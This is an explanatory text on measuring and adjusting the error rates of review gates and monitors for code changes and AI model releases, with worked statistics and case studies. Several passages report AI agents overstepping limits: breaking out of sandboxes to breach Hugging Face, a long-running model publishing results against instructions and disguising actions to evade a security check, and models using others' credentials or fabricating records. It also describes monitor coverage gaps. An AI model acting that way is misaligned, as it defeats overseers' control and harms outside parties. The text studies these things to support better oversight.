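Contraction evaluates decisions people have already made. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied how a learner can improve while still making decisions, in a setting they called apple tasting. The learner judges items one at a time and finds out the right answer only for the items it accepts, much as someone can tell whether an apple is rotten only by biting it. The three researchers showed how to convert a method that expects feedback on every decision into one that needs feedback only on accepted items, though the converted method makes some extra mistakes. Under the definition in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), a wrong rejection still counts as a mistake even though the learner never finds out about it.

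The extra mistakes come from the lack of feedback on blocked candidates. Suppose 10,000 candidates arrive in 100 types, with 100 candidates of each type, and at most one type is acceptable. A gate that received the correct answer after every decision could block everything until its first mistake, then pass that type from then on, making one mistake in total. With one-sided feedback, the gate has to pass a candidate to reveal whether its type is acceptable. Passing one candidate of each type might result in 99 missed risks, while checking none might result in 100 false blocks. Checking some types at random improves the worst case somewhat, but the gate will still make far more than one mistake.

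The 100 here is the square root of 10,000. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, proved that this pattern is general. If one of the learner's candidate rules is always right, the expected number of mistakes over T decisions under one-sided feedback can stay constant, grow with √T or grow with T. With full feedback, it can only stay constant or grow with T. Growth with √T is slow, since 100 times as many candidates lead to only about 10 times as many mistakes. Raman and colleagues also settled a question that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long had left open, by showing that when no rule is always right, a learner can still approach the best available rule under one-sided feedback whenever it could do so with full feedback.

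*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can choose which waiting item to judge next. A team with a queue of saved checkpoints could likewise start with the ones it expects to learn most from, but it would still learn nothing from a checkpoint it rejects.

The mathematics counts every mistake equally, although at a review gate a missed risk may do far more harm than a false block. It also assumes that accepting an item always reveals whether that decision was right, but Astra's poor work on safety research shows that it sometimes doesn't.

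### Releasing blocked candidates at random

A team could get an unbiased estimate of how often a gate's blocks are wrong by releasing a few blocked candidates at random and tracking the results. This is a good idea for a rule about code formatting.

Releasing blocked candidates to check the gate's decisions quickly becomes expensive when mistakes are serious. In the example of a thousand candidates, about 27% of blocks were correct, so releasing 10 blocked candidates would let through 2.7 unacceptable ones on average. If a missed risk costs $200,000 and a false block costs $20,000, the experiment would do about $540,000 of harm and save about $146,000 in delays, a net cost of nearly $400,000 for information about only 10 candidates.

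For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the experiment is unacceptable at any sample size. A single release could do more harm than the company could prevent with what it learned, and the people at risk never agreed to take part. A company can instead run a blocked model on isolated computers, but the model may behave differently with real users and tools.

Developers therefore need ways to estimate a gate's errors without letting dangerous candidates out.

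### Running a gate without enforcing it

A company can run a new gate in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them, while the existing process still determines what goes through. Suppose the new gate checks 1,000 code changes that the existing process passed, and would have blocked 60 of them. Three months later, the company looks at which of the 1,000 changes caused an incident.

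| | Caused an incident | Caused none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gate would have blocked | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| New gate would have passed | 4 | 936 | 940 |

This method estimates both errors more directly than any other described here. The company's new gate would have missed 4 of the 16 faulty changes (25%) and stopped 48 of the 984 others (about 5%).

Some of the 48 apparent false blocks may prove correct, because some faults take longer than three months to show. The trial also leaves out everything the existing process blocked, so the estimates apply only to using the new gate in addition to that process. Teams may also behave differently once the gate can stop them, for example by tuning their work to raise its score.

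Shadow mode is also unsafe when the new gate is the only protection. If the gate flags a serious danger during the trial, someone should act on the flag, even though this spoils the measurement.

OpenAI's monitoring of training partly resembles shadow mode. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that when a training sample sets off a misalignment monitor, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training to avoid teaching the model to hide its misconduct. Training can also continue during investigations, although some critical alerts can pause the work automatically.

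### Auditing a sample of passes

To estimate how many risks a running gate misses, a company can choose at random from the candidates that the gate passed and examine them much more thoroughly than the gate did. The choice has to be random because auditors who look only at candidates that drew complaints will learn only about the faults that people notice.

OpenAI uses probes as the cheapest layer of its monitoring, and it sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer, an AI reviewer. Activity from frontier model training runs and from the company's own use of its coding agent skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer.

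Anthropic samples some of its internal traffic far more thinly, reviewing only 0.2% of it, according to the company's August risk report as cited in Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). That part of the traffic included the incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outside systems without permission during cybersecurity evaluations.

A 0.2% random sample yields 2,000 sessions from a million, which is plenty for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but it is a very poor way to catch a particular incident. If an incident involves 10 sessions, a 0.2% sample has about a 2% chance of including any of them, while a 5% sample has about a 40% chance. A company that needs to stop incidents has to monitor all sessions in some way and use the random sample to check that monitoring.

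### Three faults in 300

Suppose a gate has passed 5,000 candidates. Auditors re-examine 300 of them, chosen at random, and find 3 unacceptable. The best estimate is that 1% of the passes were wrong, or 50 missed risks in total.

With only three findings, the estimate is very uncertain. The standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 10 to 145 missed risks. The limits are set there because auditors would find three or more faults only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.2%, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 2.9%.

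A gate's miss rate depends on how many unacceptable candidates it caught as well as how many it passed, so a 1% error rate among passes doesn't by itself show that the miss rate is low. Suppose the gate caught 100 unacceptable candidates.

| | Missed risks | Correct blocks | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Best estimate | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| High end of the interval | 145 | 100 | 59% |

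So, based on this audit, the gate may be catching anywhere from four to nine in ten unacceptable candidates. Auditing four times as many candidates (1,200) and finding 12 faults would cut the uncertainty roughly in half, narrowing the range to about 26 to 87 missed risks.

Auditors can get more from the same effort by concentrating on candidates that only just passed. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 passes were close to the threshold and 4,500 were well clear of it. Auditors check 150 from each group and find 6 faults among the close passes and 1 among the clear ones. Scaling up each group separately gives about 20 faults in the first and 30 in the second, which again makes 50. Pooling the 7 findings would have given about 117, because close passes were overrepresented in the sample. Most of the estimated faults come from the one finding among the clear passes, so the company shouldn't neglect that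 group.

The auditors' own mistakes can easily distort counts this small. If they wrongly flag 1% of acceptable candidates, they will report about 3 faults in 300 even when the gate has missed none, so someone should independently confirm every finding. If they also recognise only 60% of real faults, 3 confirmed findings point to about 83 missed risks instead of 50.

This is a practical worry because audits of AI agents increasingly depend on other AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). METR spent roughly $400,000 on computing to have AI read them, but its investigators still had doubts about the accuracy of the AI's account. A company that audits this way should have people check everything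 the AI auditor flagged and a random sample of what it cleared.

### When the audit finds nothing

If the 300 audited candidates had all been acceptable, it would be wrong to conclude that the gate misses nothing. If the true rate of unacceptable passes is p, the chance of finding none in n audits is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

upper bound = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean audits, a company can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its passes are unacceptable, which still allows for 50 missed risks among 5,000. (The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The interval in the previous example put 2.5% on each side, and by that standard the bound would be about 1.2%.)

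For rare catastrophes, the rule asks for impossible numbers of audits.

| Clean audits | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 1 in 17 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 5,000 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

A company that has released 50 models without a disaster can't rule out a 6% chance of disaster per release from that record alone. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the threshold for blocking was 1 in 50,000. To show that the true rate was below that, a company would need 150,000 releases without a disaster, and no company will ever release that many models.

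Even these bounds are optimistic. The rule assumes that auditors recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 60% of faults, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n. The rule also assumes that the next candidate will resemble the previous ones, but AI companies are trying to make each model more capable than the last.

OpenAI deliberately searches for rare failures by giving auditor agents a lot of computing power to explore how a model might misbehave. These agents change the task or the environment, watch what the model does and adjust their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and making up records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards would catch this behaviour.

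Auditor agents that search for trouble are much better than a random audit at discovering that a dangerous failure is possible. They can't replace the random audit, however, because ordinary users mostly aren't looking for trouble. If the agents provoke a failure in 40 of 1,000 attempts, we can't infer that the failure would occur in 4% of normal use.

### Reviewing blocks without knowing the verdict

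To measure false blocks, a company can have new reviewers judge a random sample of blocked candidates. The reviewers shouldn't know what the gate decided, since someone who has just read a report of a serious failure is likely to agree with it. Some candidates that passed should be mixed in, because reviewers who received only blocked ones could guess the verdict.

Suppose reviewers get 60 blocked candidates mixed with 60 passed ones and judge 40 of the blocked candidates acceptable. Then an estimated 67% of blocks are false, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 78%. The whole interval is above half, so the gate is probably stopping more good candidates than bad ones. That may be justified if missed risks would do enough harm, but the company should know it is making this trade-off.

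This method measures disagreement between reviewers, which isn't the same as error. Nobody releases the 40 candidates, so nobody learns whether the gate or the second reviewers were right. If both rely on the same benchmarks, they may also make the same mistakes. In Maiorano's study of a marketing assistant, two people who judged the same answers agreed only modestly, and dangerous capabilities are harder to judge than marketing copy. It helps to give the second reviewers more time and better tests than the gate had.

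A company can't use appeals to measure its gate's errors. Teams appeal when they expect to win, so appealed blocks are probably wrong more often than the rest. But a team with a deadline may rework an acceptable candidate because that is faster than appealing, and this false block will never appear in the appeal statistics.

### Planting known faults

A company can be surest of what a gate should decide when it creates the candidate itself. It can break a copy of a model on purpose, or add a known bug to a code change, and submit it to the gate without warning the reviewers. If the gate catches 45 of 50 planted faults, its estimated miss rate is 10%, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. The company gets this estimate quickly, without waiting for a missed fault to harm someone. Someone outside the review team must keep a list of the planted candidates and remove any that pass.

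Planted faults can be easier to catch than real ones, because people plant the kinds of fault they can imagine and probably designed the gate to catch the same kinds. Comparing the gate's miss rate on planted faults with an estimate from a random audit helps to expose this. If a gate misses 10% of planted faults but the audit suggests it misses a third of real ones, the planted faults are probably too easy.

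Planted faults also don't measure false blocks. To measure those, the company can plant acceptable candidates that look suspicious, such as a code change that deletes thousands of lines that are no longer needed.

OpenAI tests its monitors in a similar way. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has sections on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. Diario TI reports that the company also uses synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on the related models GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had optimised the instructions for Sol. The company gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't judge how well even the Sol monitors work.

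### Replaying the Hugging Face attack

A company can also replay a past incident to see whether its current checks would catch it. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, using monitoring it had strengthened since. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes the responders would have had enough time to step in.

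This is useful evidence, because if the new monitoring had missed the attack that prompted it, OpenAI would have known that it wasn't ready. A developer can repeat such a replay after every change to the monitors to check that the change didn't break them.

But it is one success in one attempt. A monitor that caught only 5% of possible incidents would still pass a test on one randomly chosen incident one time in twenty. This attack wasn't chosen at random, either. OpenAI strengthened the system after studying it, so the system should catch it. NDTV Profit also cautions that a simulation after the event doesn't establish that OpenAI would detect similar incidents in time. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check of the result.

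The monitors were on during the replay, whereas in July OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors on the cybersecurity evaluations where the attack began. The wider coverage since then may matter more than any improvement in the monitors, but a replay can't show whether that coverage is complete.

A replay also can't show that people would have responded to the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One security tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack. Diario TI reports that under the new system, only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour, and OpenAI limits most others to working hours. If an evaluation triggered an alert late on a Friday, the wait for working hours could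 use up much of the 30-hour head start. To test the response, OpenAI would have to run an unannounced drill and time how long staff take to stop the agents.

A replay of a single attack can't measure false alarms either. A monitor that raised an alert every half-hour, whatever the agents were doing, would have done just as well in the replay. The company needs to run the same monitors on ordinary activity and count how often they raise an alert.

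The breach OpenAI caught during training in September is better evidence in one respect, because the monitors were running live and a person responded. But it is only one case, and we know about it because the monitors worked.

A more convincing test would use many incidents. OpenAI could fix the design of its monitors, gather 20 incidents that the designers had never seen, including some from other companies, and mix them with thousands of ordinary sessions. If the monitors caught 18 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 68% to 99%. Even this estimate would probably be too high, because the test could include only incidents that somebody had noticed.

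## Changing thresholds in the light of experience

Estimates of a gate's errors are useful only if the company acts on them, usually by moving the threshold. The company needs a fixed procedure for this because teams complain about a false block the same day, while a missed risk may go unnoticed for months. If it only responds to complaints, it will gradually loosen its gates.

### A procedure in eight steps

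Suppose a gate gives every code change a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks changes that score at or above a threshold. The company could set that threshold as follows:

1. Run the gate in shadow mode and record the scores.
2. Label past cases. People work out which changes were really faulty, without seeing the scores.
3. Fix a limit on the miss rate and a shortlist of thresholds before comparing the scores with the labels.
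4. For each threshold, calculate the highest miss rate and the highest false-block rate that fit the data.
5. Choose the most lenient threshold whose highest plausible miss rate is within the limit. If none qualifies, improve the tests or label more cases.
6. Confirm the choice on fresh cases that played no part in it.
7. Enforce the threshold.
8. Review it on set dates, and also after a trigger such as a serious missed risk, a new model or a change to the tests.

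In this invented example, the company has labelled 300 faulty changes and 1,000 acceptable ones, and wants to miss no more than 10% of faulty changes.

| Block at a score of | Faulty changes missed, of 300 | Highest plausible miss rate | Acceptable changes blocked, of 1,000 | Highest plausible false-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 60 (20%) | 26% | 10 (1%) | 2.1% |
| 60 or more | 24 (8%) | 12.8% | 30 (3%) | 4.6% |
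| 40 or more | 15 (5%) | 9.1% | 70 (7%) | 9.3% |
| 20 or more | 6 (2%) | 5.0% | 200 (20%) | 23% |

A threshold of 60 missed 8% of the faulty changes in the sample, but its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 12.8%. The company should choose 40 instead, even though that blocks more than twice as many acceptable changes. If the gate then misses 10 of 200 new faulty changes, its highest plausible miss rate based on those cases alone is about 8%, and the company can enforce the threshold.

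More data may later justify loosening the threshold. Suppose that by the next review the company has labelled another 900 faulty changes, and a threshold of 60 would have missed 63 of them, or 7%. The highest plausible miss rate at that threshold is now 9.4%, so the company can adopt it and cut false blocks from about 7% to 3%.

Shadow mode can show whether results on old data hold up in practice. Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, freezes deployments during live events, which blocks every code change although only about 5% have historically caused incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model meant to flag only the risky ones. On unseen data from 2024, 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky, and it caught 78.8% of all risky changes. The team planned to run it in shadow mode during live events next.

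That trial matters because precision depends on the base rate. For example, if half of the changes in the test set were risky, the model's precision would fall to about 40% where only 5% of changes are risky. The model would also let through about a fifth of the risky changes that a freeze would have stopped.

### Pollanen's certificate

The limits in the invented table come from the exact Clopper–Pearson method, adjusted for comparing several thresholds. Four thresholds with two error rates each make eight limits. If each limit had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 40%. The company therefore divides the 5% by eight and calculates each limit to have at most a 0.625% chance of being wrong. By the union bound, the chance that any of them is wrong is then at most 5%, however the errors are related.

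Pollanen uses the same adjustment to certify an r-of-k gate. The team collects labelled good and flawed candidates and fixes a shortlist of gates. For each gate, it calculates the highest plausible chance that a flawed candidate gets through (q) and the lowest plausible chance that a good one does (s). With R flawed candidates for every good one, it then has:

lowest plausible release precision = lowest s / (lowest s + R × highest q)

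The team chooses the smallest r for which this figure meets its target. The guarantee holds even though the team tried every gate on the same data. It also doesn't depend on how correlated the tests are, because the team measures the whole gate's results directly instead of predicting them from the separate tests.

The certificate can require hundreds of thousands of labelled cases. Pollanen considers a shortlist of 20 gates, 100 flawed candidates for every good one and a target of 99% release precision. If the gate keeps at least 30% of good candidates, the team needs about 221,000 labelled flawed candidates, none of which may get through. If the gate keeps only 9.7%, the team needs about 682,000. With only one gate on the shortlist, the team would still need about 122,000 at the 30% level.

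Most of that burden arises because good candidates are rare and the target is high. Labeling 57 flawed candidates would be enough if there were equal numbers of good and flawed candidates, the target were 90%, the shortlist had five gates, and the gate kept at least 80% of good candidates and let no flawed ones through. That many would be feasible for a team that reviews routine code changes, but not for one that releases three frontier models a year.

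The labelled cases must also be independent and representative of future cases. Checkpoints from one training run share data and a base model, so 500 of them may provide much less evidence than 500 unrelated models. A team can't recalculate the limit as cases arrive and stop as soon as it likes the answer. If it plans ten reviews of the same growing sample, it can give each review a tenth of the 5% chance of error.

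In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) apply nearly the same method to a model that answers only when its uncertainty score is low enough. They limit the share of wrong answers among those the model gives. If no threshold on the shortlist qualifies, their procedure reports that the target is unattainable, which is more honest than using the strictest threshold without evidence that it meets the target.

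The paper's proof requires a shortlist of thresholds fixed in advance and divides the allowed chance of error by the number of thresholds on it. But the algorithm in the paper tries every score in the data as a threshold and leaves out the division, so an engineer who copied the algorithm would lose the guarantee.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control needs fewer cases, but its guarantee is weaker. To limit the miss rate, a company takes n candidates it knows to be unacceptable and finds the most lenient threshold that satisfies:

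n/(n + 1) × miss rate in the sample + 1/(n + 1) ≤ limit

The extra 1/(n + 1) counts the next unacceptable candidate as a miss. With 100 cases and a limit of 10%, the sample may contain up to 9 misses. An exact limit with 95% confidence would allow only 4, even for a single threshold.

The methods differ because conformal risk control keeps the miss rate within 10% only on average, over all the samples that the company might have drawn. A company that drew easy cases by chance could end up with a threshold that misses more than 10%. After 9 misses in 100, the true rate could plausibly be about 15%. The exact limit is designed to make such thresholds rare.

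This makes conformal risk control a reasonable choice for a routine gate that a company recalibrates often, since a bad threshold will soon be replaced. It is a poor choice for a gate that guards against irreversible harm, because its guarantee holds only on average and a single bad threshold could let that harm through.

*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a system that answers questions about Bangladesh's labour law. The system gives each claim in a draft answer a trust score, based mostly on whether the legal passages it cites exist and match its quotations. A gate then releases only claims above a threshold. The researchers set a limit of 10% for false acceptances and measured 8.1% in an evaluation with 500 questions. If no threshold meets the limit, the gate rejects every claim.

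All these methods assume that future cases resemble past ones. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. AI development regularly breaks it because both the candidates and the models that judge them keep changing.

### Recalibrating after a model change

*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, October 2026) measured how badly a threshold can transfer from one model to another. The researchers built an assistant that follows a conversation and decides at each pause whether to offer the user a hint of one to three words. A hint was needed at about 12% of the 28,058 pauses in their test. For each of six models, they worked out which threshold would give a false-alarm rate of 2%, where a false alarm is an unneeded hint.

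| Model making the decision | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Share of needed hints it would trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.205 | 55% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.355 | 66% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.680 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.710 | 70% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.725 | 69% |

The highest threshold is 3.5 times the lowest. If a developer replaced the smallest Gemma model with SmolLM2 and kept the threshold at 0.205, the false-alarm rate would rise from 2% to more than 10%. The opposite swap would lower the rate to below 1%, but the assistant would stay silent at many of the pauses where it should have helped.

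A model that ranks cases better doesn't necessarily give more accurate probabilities. RoBERTa-large ranked the pauses best but was the worst calibrated, with an average gap of about 30 percentage points between its probabilities and the real frequencies. A developer who applied the threshold F/(F + M) directly to those probabilities would be using the wrong cutoff.

Offering hints is very different from stopping a dangerous training run. The models were also small, and a language model had written the conversations and labelled the pauses, so developers should not expect the same factor of 3.5 elsewhere. But the scores differ because each model learns its own scale in training, which can also happen when a developer upgrades an AI monitor or judge. The developer should not rely on the old threshold until someone has tested the new model on labelled cases. Even a test with 20 false alarms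 in 1,000 harmless cases would only place the false-alarm rate between about 1.2% and 3.1%, so 50 cases are not enough.

As with AI judges, a new candidate also needs fresh labels of its own, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

### Meta's risk scores

Meta has used adjustable thresholds for code for several years. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes models that estimate how likely a change is to cause a serious incident affecting users. Meta sets the threshold by choosing what share of changes to stop: 5% at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix an outage; 10% when the possible effect on users is moderate; and 50% in periods such as Black Friday.

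The researchers tested the models on 181,052 past changes, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused serious incidents. The older model in the table is a simple statistical formula based on facts such as the size of the change and the author's experience. The newer one is a language model that Meta trained on past code changes and incidents.

| Share of changes stopped | Incidents caught by the older model | Incidents caught by the newer model | Changes stopped per incident caught (newer model) |
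|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Stopping 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would catch the same percentage of incidents, so both models are much better than chance. But each tightening gains less than the one before. Going from 10% to 50% stops about 72,000 more changes to catch about 141 more incidents, or roughly 500 changes per incident. That is worthwhile only if an incident does about 500 times as much harm as a delayed change, which could easily be true on Black Friday but probably isn't on an ordinary day.

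These results show how many incidents the gate would have interrupted, but some of those might still have happened. An engineer whose change is stopped can reduce its risk, wait until the freeze ends or ask a manager for an exception. A change that lands unmodified on Monday may cause the same incident, although more people will be there to fix it.

Some Meta teams had frozen large parts of the codebase in sensitive periods, a much blunter rule than using risk scores. Meta (2025) reports that the scores helped it eliminate major freezes, and that during one partner event in 2024 engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". It doesn't give the number of incidents. At the average rate in the 2024 study, 10,000 changes would cause about 17 serious incidents, or about four at the rate for the safer half.

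Meta later let software approve some changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Meta relaxed one of its risk thresholds so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify instead of the safest 25%, and the approval rate reached 60.31%. Changes reviewed by the system caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often.

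That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the looser threshold was safe. The changes the system handles are the easiest ones, so they should cause fewer incidents than the rest. The published rates also cover the whole rollout and don't separate the periods before and after the threshold was relaxed. To judge a looser threshold, a company should look only at the cases it newly lets through, here those between the 25th and 50th percentiles. Otherwise, the many very safe changes could hide a problem in the new group. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish cause and effect.

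With a percentile threshold, a rise in risk can also go unnoticed. If a new coding agent doubled the share of faulty changes, a gate that stops the riskiest 10% would still stop 10%. The number of blocks would look stable while the number of missed faults rose.

### Tightening automatically after failures

Google's reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use error budgets to decide when to slow down releases. A team first sets a target, for example that 99.9% of requests should succeed over four weeks. With 10 million requests, that leaves a budget of 10,000 failures. The team can keep releasing changes until the budget runs out. It then releases only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target.

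Agreeing on the rule in advance avoids an argument after an outage, when the developers want to ship and the engineers on call want to stop. The rule also gives developers a reason to test carefully, since a careless release uses up budget that later releases could need.

A review gate could have a limit on missed risks. Suppose a company allows two faulty code changes a quarter to get past a gate, and a third automatically lowers the blocking threshold until the next review. If the gate misses one fault a quarter on average, it will still miss three or more in about 8% of quarters, so the rule would tighten the gate about once every three years through bad luck alone. That is tolerable if the tightening ends on a set date. A limit can also give people a reason not to record failures, so the team that wants to release shouldn't count them.

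Meta has a similar rule for some AI-generated changes. Its staff write "runbooks", which instruct an AI agent to make one type of change, such as removing unused code. A runbook can land changes without human review only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, has low rates of reversal and rejection, and has landed a minimum number of changes. Meta gives runbooks with strong records a more lenient risk threshold and a higher daily limit, and permanently bars some that have caused incidents.

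The minimum number of changes matters greatly. At the 0.17% incident rate from the earlier study, a runbook of average safety would get through 100 changes without an incident about 84% of the time. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,800 changes without an incident to show that a runbook was safer than average.

Error budgets suit failures that are frequent and repairable. If the failure is the theft of a frontier model, no number of failures is acceptable, and tightening the gate afterwards is too late. For such risks, a company can instead count near misses, such as an agent leaving its sandbox without doing harm, and tighten the gate after the first one.

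### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI tightened its safeguards after near misses in 2026 and then began to ease them. The case involved a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods and that its staff had tried out internally. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry.

Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it and sometimes found one. In one case it published results outside the company despite an instruction to share them only internally. In another it disguised its actions to get past an automatic security check. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this behaviour, and controls that checked one action at a time could miss it because each step might seem acceptable on its own.

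After pausing access, OpenAI found that improving the model's results on tests built from the incidents also made it behave more safely in real use. OpenAI trained the model further, used the monitor that follows whole sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

When OpenAI replayed some earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, as of 20 July, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

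OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative. It has since adjusted them to reduce needless interruptions and says this has not weakened them. Starting strict and then easing off is sensible, because a company knows least about a new kind of failure just after discovering it.

However, OpenAI doesn't say how many interruptions it removed or how it checked that the monitor still caught real problems. If an adjusted monitor caught all 20 incidents in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. If those incidents had also guided the monitor's design, that figure would be too optimistic, so the company would need to test the monitor on new incidents.

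Counting how often users resume a paused session isn't enough either. A user who wants the task finished may dismiss a correct warning, and if OpenAI treated every resumed session as a false alarm, it would tune the monitor to ignore real problems. Someone other than the user should check a sample of those sessions.

The repair also didn't cover all of OpenAI's work. In the same month, its agents attacked Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors on. After a missed risk, a company should check its other gates for the same gap before it starts loosening the one it repaired.

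### Good and bad reasons for loosening a rule

A company has a good reason to loosen a gate if new data show that a more lenient threshold still meets the limit, as in the invented example. Better safeguards can also justify it, because they reduce the harm from a missed risk. A bad reason is that a finished model is about to fail. These reasons are hard to separate, since companies tend to examine a rule most closely when it blocks them. It helps to ask whether the company would make the same change if no model were waiting for approval.

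Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models, is a difficult case. Earlier versions required certain safeguards at each capability level and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide them. In February 2026, version 3 replaced much of this with published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs became recommendations.

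The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, writing personally, argued that the old requirements had distorted safety work. The next levels seemed to require protecting models against theft by state-backed attackers, and the employee saw no way to do that in time without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had reached such a level would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, which put staff under heavy pressure to conclude that models fell short of the level or that safeguards were on track. The employee didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

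In this account, the old policy also pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which was a partial success. But it may have drawn attention towards preventing the theft of models and away from duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

Critics objected that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The employee replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. But the employee accepted some responsibility for the impression that the promise was firm.

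The argument about distortion is partly persuasive, because people judge evidence badly when one answer would shut down their employer's main project. But a company can deal with that by having outsiders who don't share the pressure judge the evidence, while keeping the shutdown as the consequence. Version 3 moves towards outside review, although its lead author called this part experimental.

The timing also supports the critics. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next levels within two years, so the company removed the implied pause before it could apply. The author defended this by arguing that a change at the last moment would have looked much worse. That is true, but waiting would also have kept the old rule in force for longer.

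Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining shows that it can still hold back a model without the old rule. But the company chose when to delay and for how long, and a commitment is meant to cover times when a company would prefer not to delay.

No statistical method could have settled this dispute, because Anthropic had no past models at those levels from which to estimate either error. When a company changes a rule without such data, outsiders have to judge the change mainly by the process the company followed.

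### What to record

Any change to a gate's threshold or rules should leave a record of:

- the old rule, the new rule and the date of the change
- who proposed it, who approved it and who objected
- the reason, with the number of cases behind it and the limits on both error rates, or a plain statement that no such data exist
- the versions of the models and tests that produced the evidence
- every waiting candidate whose result the change would alter
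- the date of the next review and the findings that would reverse the change

In the invented example, the company would record that it moved the threshold from 40 to 60 after labelling 900 more faulty changes, and that it would return to 40 if a later review found that the miss rate could plausibly be above 10%.

A company will be most reluctant to write down the list of waiting candidates. If a looser threshold would release a model that failed last week, the people who approve the change should know that. The safest course is to judge that model by the old rule and apply the new one only to candidates that arrive later. If the company can't wait, someone with no stake in the release should decide whether the new rule applies to that model.

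## How false blocks lead to missed risks

Frequent false blocks can loosen a gate even when its threshold stays the same, because people stop taking its blocks seriously. Engineers and reviewers learn that most blocks are mistakes, so they spend less time on each one, and overriding becomes the normal response. Doctors call this loss of attention alert fatigue. When the gate stops a candidate that really is dangerous, that block looks like all the others, and someone overrides it too.

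Reviewers who habitually rush to override blocks may find the habit hard to notice. Most of the blocked candidates were acceptable, so most overrides do no harm, and reviewers keep getting evidence that they were right to hurry.

### A stricter gate that misses more

A stricter threshold can lose its benefit if the extra blocks leave reviewers less time to check each one. In an invented example, a gate screens a thousand candidates, 20 of them unacceptable. Reviewers have 67 hours to check the gate's blocks and can override any they think are wrong. At the original threshold, they have an hour per block and mistakenly override 10% of the correct blocks. At the stricter threshold, they have about 34 minutes per block and mistakenly override 25%.

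| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 18 | 19 |
| False blocks | 49 | 98 |
| Time per block | 60 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Correct blocks that reviewers override | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Unacceptable candidates that get through | 3.8 | 5.8 |

The stricter gate catches one more bad candidate, but about two more get through. If a gate catches a share c of unacceptable candidates and people override a share v of those correct blocks, the share that it really stops is:

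c × (1 − v)

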